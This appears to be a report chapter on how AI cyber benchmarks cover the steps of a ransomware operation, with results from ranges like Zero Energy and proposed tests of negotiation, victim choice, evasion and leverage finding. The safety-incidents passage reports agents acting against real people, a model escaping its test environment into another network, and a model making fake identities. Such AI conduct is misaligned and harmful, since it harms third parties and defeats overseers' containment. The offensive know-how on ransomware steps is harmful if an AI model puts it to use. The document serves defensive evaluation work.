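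**Estimates differ on what takes up most of a team's time.** When SaferAI's researchers built the baseline, they saw no shortage of vulnerable companies, which agrees with Lyne and MacColl's view that access is plentiful. They thought teams spent most of their time choosing victims, moving through networks, deploying the ransomware and negotiating. But the experts in the Delphi study described finding flaws and writing exploits as the most time-consuming work. Both can be true of different teams. A team that waits for published exploit code needs little research, while one that wants a particular company may need a lot. AI that finds flaws would save the second team far more time than the first.

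Neither study treats laundering as a step that can fail. SaferAI's researchers mention it only as a 1% to 3% fee for mixing coins, but sellers of coins known to come from crime sometimes accept 10% to 20% below the market price. The difference hardly affects their result, because money criminals lose to a launderer doesn't reduce the victim's losses. It would matter a great deal in a model where teams quit when their profits fell.

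Where the sources disagree about money that has changed hands, the market evidence deserves more weight, because prices and payments record what criminals did. It is little help with attacks that nobody has tried yet, or with how AI will affect them. Expert estimates may be the only evidence available for those questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that expressing such estimates as numbers at least makes errors easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the modelers know they have to revise it.

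The ransomware model is hard to check in this way so far. Criminals claimed 50% more victims in 2025, far less than a fivefold increase, but the fivefold figure assumes a more capable AI, unrestricted use of it by every team, and defenders who don't respond. Records of failed attempts would be a stronger test. LockBit's files show how many affiliates got stuck at each stage before capable AI agents were common, and a similar leak from a group working today would show whether fewer get stuck now.

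## Which of these steps AI cyber benchmarks test

SaferAI's experts estimated how AI would change an extortionist's chance of getting paid, and their closest evidence was a set of security puzzles. AI companies and governments now run much harder tests, but nearly all of these still measure how well a model finds software flaws or moves through a network.

### Scores in late 2026

AI companies publish many of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra the company's top rating for cyber capability, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI has retired its own CTF tasks because its models now solve nearly all of them.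 It also reports no score on Cybench or BountyBench, the two benchmarks SaferAI used.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges. One is The Last Ones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as a simulated company network where the attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences. Its designers also left no deliberate way in, according to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has its own sets of challenges.

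| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert CTF tasks | Find a hidden string | Claude Mythos Preview, 73% |
| The Last Ones | Steal data from a weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Break into a well-defended network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | GPT-6 Astra, 100% |
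| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various programs | GPT-6 Cyber, 48.5% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | GPT-6 Astra, 99.2% within four tries |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra, 86 of 226 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with many steps | GPT-6 Astra, 59% on average |

The CTF score comes from the AI Security Institute, which notes that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. The ExploitGym score comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) and is for a specialised model that OpenAI released in November.

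OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated the ExploitBench result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to get in. But it also did well on a newer set of flaws that became public after its training data ended, and found two previously unknown flaws while working on them.

Difficulty labels can also mislead. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. A challenge's difficulty for people is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will solve it, although neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, "Elite".

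Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw one. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

#### The Zero Energy result

The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the institute expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this range is very likely above 78%.

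The hypothetical crew from the first section spends $10,000 on technical work per intrusion, about 60 times the median cost of a run. If its victims' networks were like Zero Energy, that work would cost very little. One agent running around the clock could complete about 47 intrusions a month, but the crew could still negotiate with only eight victims and launder ransoms from five.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the range differs from real networks. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, so they started roughly where a criminal would after buying a foothold. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which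 a criminal using the public version would have to get around.

### Coverage of each step

The table below marks a step as tested if a model's score depends on completing that step in real software or a realistic network. It marks a step as partly tested if the test simplifies the step or covers only part of it. The Anthropic column covers ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, the four tests that Anthropic names in its summary of results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The OpenAI column covers the tests in GPT-6 Astra's system card, including Irregular's. The Google column covers the 50 private challenges Google DeepMind used for a test it reported in 2025.

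| Step | Cybench | BountyBench | UK ranges | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a victim | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | partly |
| Getting servers, domains and accounts | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | partly | tested | tested | tested | tested | partly |
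| Deceiving an employee to get in | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Moving through the network | untested | untested | tested | untested | tested | partly |
| Staying hidden from defenders | untested | untested | untested | untested | partly | partly |
| Reaching and copying valuable data | untested | untested | tested | untested | partly | partly |
| Encrypting files and destroying backups | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
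| Finding leverage in stolen files | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Keeping a crew together | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Negotiating a ransom | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Laundering the money | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |

Software flaws are the only step that all six columns cover. Seven of the 12 steps have no test. One of the seven, encrypting files and destroying backups, is technical, and it strongly affects whether a victim pays and how long it takes to recover. A test that checked whether the victim could get its files back would have caught JADEPUFFER's failure to save its key.

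Other indexes stop at a similar point. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores models on a seven-step attack that begins with reconnaissance and ends when the attacker controls the network, before an extortionist would copy any files. Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next-best model 49, but the ranking also depends on the software used with the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking changed when the consultancy paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18, with additional attack software. Criminals can add such tools too, so a low score for a model on its own offers little reassurance.

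### Capability as one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's position paper, cited in the infrastructure section for its comparison of ChatGPT and Freenom, argues that benchmarks supply only part of a risk assessment. An assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark's designers identify a hazard when they choose a skill to test, and the score helps estimate its frequency. The paper argues that the rest depends on facts about attackers that no score contains.

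They list four reasons why attackers might adopt an AI tool:

- It makes an existing operation much cheaper.
- It lets them attack many more victims at once.
- People with little expertise can use it.
- It gets past defences at least as well as their current methods.

The harm a tool causes depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers. A tool that saves a skilled crew an hour a week might be popular but cause little harm.

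They warn that researchers can spend years on a threat that attackers ignore. A 2013 paper, cited more than 18,000 times by the time they wrote, showed that tiny, calculated changes to an image can fool an image classifier. They knew of no documented case of criminals using this method to cause harm in a working system, and people who wanted to fool cameras wore masks instead.

#### Their own 100-prompt test

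Lukošiūtė and Swanda demonstrated their approach by testing chatbots as assistants to a human attacker. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased questions of the kind someone might ask partway through an intrusion and sorted them by ATT&CK tactic. A question could count towards several tactics.

| Tactic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | 23 |
| Persistence | 18 |
| Discovery | 17 |
| Collection | 17 |
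| Privilege Escalation | 16 |
| Credential Access | 16 |
| Execution | 9 |
| Command and Control | 7 |
| Reconnaissance | 3 |
| Resource Development | 0 |
| Initial Access | 0 |
| Lateral Movement | 0 |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticize existing benchmarks, but their own test also ended up covering the steps that are easiest to score. It has little on what happens before the break-in and hardly anything on what the attacker does at the end, and their table has no row for Exfiltration or Impact. They explain that they needed detailed questions whose answers a computer could check, and that questions about initial access depend on the exact target.

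Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with at least 90% of the questions. Claude and GPT-4 answered just over half correctly, while Gemini answered a third correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because an assistant that speeds up known techniques doesn't enable a complete beginner to carry out an attack or a crew to attack far more victims.

That judgement was about chatbots answering questions, and it no longer describes what AI can do for an attacker. The paper anticipated this change. It said that automating ransomware after a break-in might be relatively easy and would save a lot of labour, and that an openly available tool for this would increase the risk considerably.

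The main objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach is that nobody can reliably predict which skills will become dangerous, so it is safer to test many of them and treat high scores as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The last two years support the objection for technical skills, because scores rose before criminals began using agents. But benchmarks can't give early warning about negotiation or fraud unless they test those skills, so the objection also supports testing more steps.

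### Choosing tasks by bottleneck

Google DeepMind had already tried to choose tasks that matter to attackers. After the cost survey described in the previous section, Rodriguez and colleagues picked 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Each challenge tested at least one skill that they had linked to a bottleneck. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could enter up to 30 commands per challenge.

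It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The paper gives success rates by skill as percentages, which fit the following counts.

| Skill | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Gathering information | 1 of 9 | 11% |
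| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 1 of 16 | 6% |

The model often made small errors in commands or kept retrying variations of an approach that had failed. Those results are now out of date. In Irregular's smaller "Atomic" challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. The two sets of challenges differ, but exploitation seems to have gone from the weakest skill to one of the strongest, while evasion has improved far less. Evasion is the skill spies need most, but ransomware crews that finish within a day need it less than any other skill.

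All 50 of the carefully selected tasks were still CTF challenges. A model passed if a hidden string appeared in its commands or their output. This works for tasks with a definite right answer, such as reading a protected file, but not for ransom negotiation, which has no such string to find. The survey that guided the selection also followed the attack chain, so negotiation and laundering were never considered.

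### The case for the existing tests

Most of these attacks require technical skill, even when it isn't what limits an experienced crew. A model that cannot move through a network cannot replace an affiliate, however persuasive it is. Tests of technical skill can therefore rule out some dangers, as they did for several years.

Technical tests are also useful for assessing the worst cases. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial equipment, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. An attacker could cause the first two without anyone paying a ransom. For saboteurs and spies facing well-defended targets, breaking in and reaching the right system can be the hard part, and Zero Energy measures much of that directly.

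Researchers can also repeat a technical test exactly, by resetting a simulated network, running a new model on it a dozen times and comparing the results with last year's. Tests of negotiation with a person are harder to repeat because each conversation goes differently and the person playing the victim learns from earlier rounds.

Safety used to be another clear advantage, but incidents in 2026 have weakened it. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest tests, and had resumed most of its work by October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Booz Allen describes a more serious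 case in July, when a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

The usual remedy is to cut the test off from the internet, as the institute did for Zero Energy. An isolated test can't include anything an attacker does with the outside world, such as researching a company, registering a domain or talking to an employee. Safety requirements are therefore one reason benchmarks focus on technical steps, and the incidents will probably increase that focus.

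### Evidence from outside cybersecurity

Researchers in other fields have tested some of the missing skills. Most of the experiments below used models far behind today's. Newer models can presumably do at least as well, so the successes still count, but the failures reveal little about what AI can do in 2026.

**Deception by email.** In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers either ordinary spam, phishing emails by human experts, or personal phishing emails that AI had written after researching them online. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for the experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Related work by Heiding, cited by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, found that automation has a large initial cost but is likely to pay off for attackers with many targets. The experiment measured clicks, which are only a first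 step, and the volunteers' employers were not trying to protect them.

**Voice fraud.** Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. This is only partly relevant to calls like Silent Ransom Group's. Its callers posed as IT staff whom the lawyers had probably never spoken to, so they needed a plausible story more than a particular voice.

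**Negotiation.** Researchers at MIT held a competition in 2025 in which AI agents bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Friendly agents reached agreement more often, while domineering ones got better terms when they did. Extortionists face a similar trade-off, since demanding more money makes payment less likely. But these agents were dividing the gains from a deal both sides wanted, and none had to decide whether to trust a criminal.

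**Running a business.** Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation from Andon Labs, had models run a vending machine for months. The best model earned more on average than a human did, but every model sometimes failed and never recovered, for example after misreading a delivery date. Anthropic then let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude lost money, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. JADEPUFFER's ransom note may also have contained made-up payment details. Today's agents work reliably for much longer, so victims probably can't count on such mistakes to stop a criminal enterprise.

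Attackers' behaviour, such as FulcrumSec's use of a stolen database in a negotiation, is better evidence about document analysis than any of these tests.

Safety tests sometimes reveal unscored skills by accident. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities during simulated attacks on volunteers who maintain free software. Creating fake identities is part of obtaining accounts and deceiving people, two steps the table lists as untested. The finding shows that the model will try such things in a simulation, but not how often they would fool a real person or an identity check.

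### What a test of a non-technical step could look like

Cyber benchmarks could be designed like OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI asked experts what holds back people trying to misuse biology, and one answer was a lack of hands-on laboratory experience. It then had scientists write test questions based on procedures they had used themselves, adding realistic mistakes and asking what had gone wrong. The answers are not online. Twelve experts took the same test, and GPT-6 Astra scored above their 80th percentile.

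**Negotiation.** Evaluators could do something similar with professional ransom negotiators, who would play victims in invented cases. Each would get a private limit on what they could pay, based on the company's backups, the stolen files and the legal cost of paying. The score should be the average payment over all cases, with refusals counted as zero. A model that gets paid in six of ten cases, at $120,000 each, averages $72,000 per case, while a human who gets paid in four of ten, at $150,000 each, averages $60,000. Averaging only the completed deals would wrongly rank the human higher.

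**Choosing victims.** Incident-response firms know which past clients paid, so they could remove the names from old cases, ask a model to predict which clients paid, and compare its predictions with a simple rule based on revenue. In the earlier example, the invented crew's screen kept 40 of 50 payers and a tenth of the other 950 companies. If a model kept the same payers but only a twentieth of the others, the crew would avoid about 48 wasted attacks and earn about $950,000 more, which is 70% of what it would gain if its technical work were free. The firms would have to keep the model's reasoning private, since it would be just as useful to criminals.

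**Staying hidden.** Evaluators could use a range with defenders who investigate alerts, change passwords and replace machines, and score a model on its daily risk of discovery. To have an even chance of lasting as long as the median espionage intrusion, a model would need to keep that risk to 0.6% or less. To be 95% confident that it had done so, evaluators would need about 500 days of operation without a detection. They could run 50 networks for ten days each, but this would miss problems that arise only after months, such as a company replacing its whole login system.

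**Finding leverage.** Evaluators could hide a known number of damaging documents among a million harmless invented ones and measure how many a model finds, how long it takes and what it costs. A lawyer could then judge whether the documents it found would change a client's decision to pay. This is the easiest of the four tests to build, and it doesn't involve deceiving real people.

All of these tests need a comparison with what a criminal can do without AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend this for technical tests too, and they also want evaluators to report costs. The Zero Energy results include costs, and evaluators could report them for negotiation as well. A model that bargains slightly worse than a human specialist but can handle a hundred victims at once would raise a crew's limit above eight victims a month.

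### Steps that no laboratory can capture

Some steps, such as ransom negotiation, depend on the decisions of people who have something to lose. An actor playing a chief executive has no idle factory and won't face shareholders or prosecutors afterwards. A simulated negotiation can show whether one negotiator does better than another, but it can't predict what share of real victims will pay.

Laundering is even harder to simulate, and testing it with real funds would be a crime. Evaluators could build a mock exchange and see whether a model gets money through it, but the result would depend on how strict they made the exchange. Whether a real transfer succeeds depends on what a bank's staff notice, which accounts the police are watching and whether a broker keeps the money.

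Trust between criminals develops too slowly for a test to reproduce, because an operator earns a reputation by paying affiliates for years. The risk of arrest builds up over a similar period, so a model that makes no mistakes in a week-long exercise might still leave a record that identifies its user three years later.

Researchers have to study these steps in real operations. AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want the companies to share more of this information with independent analysts, but warn that the companies will see less of it if criminals move to open-weight models. Researchers can also use payment records, frozen accounts and leaked chats, and this evidence does not depend on which model an attacker uses.
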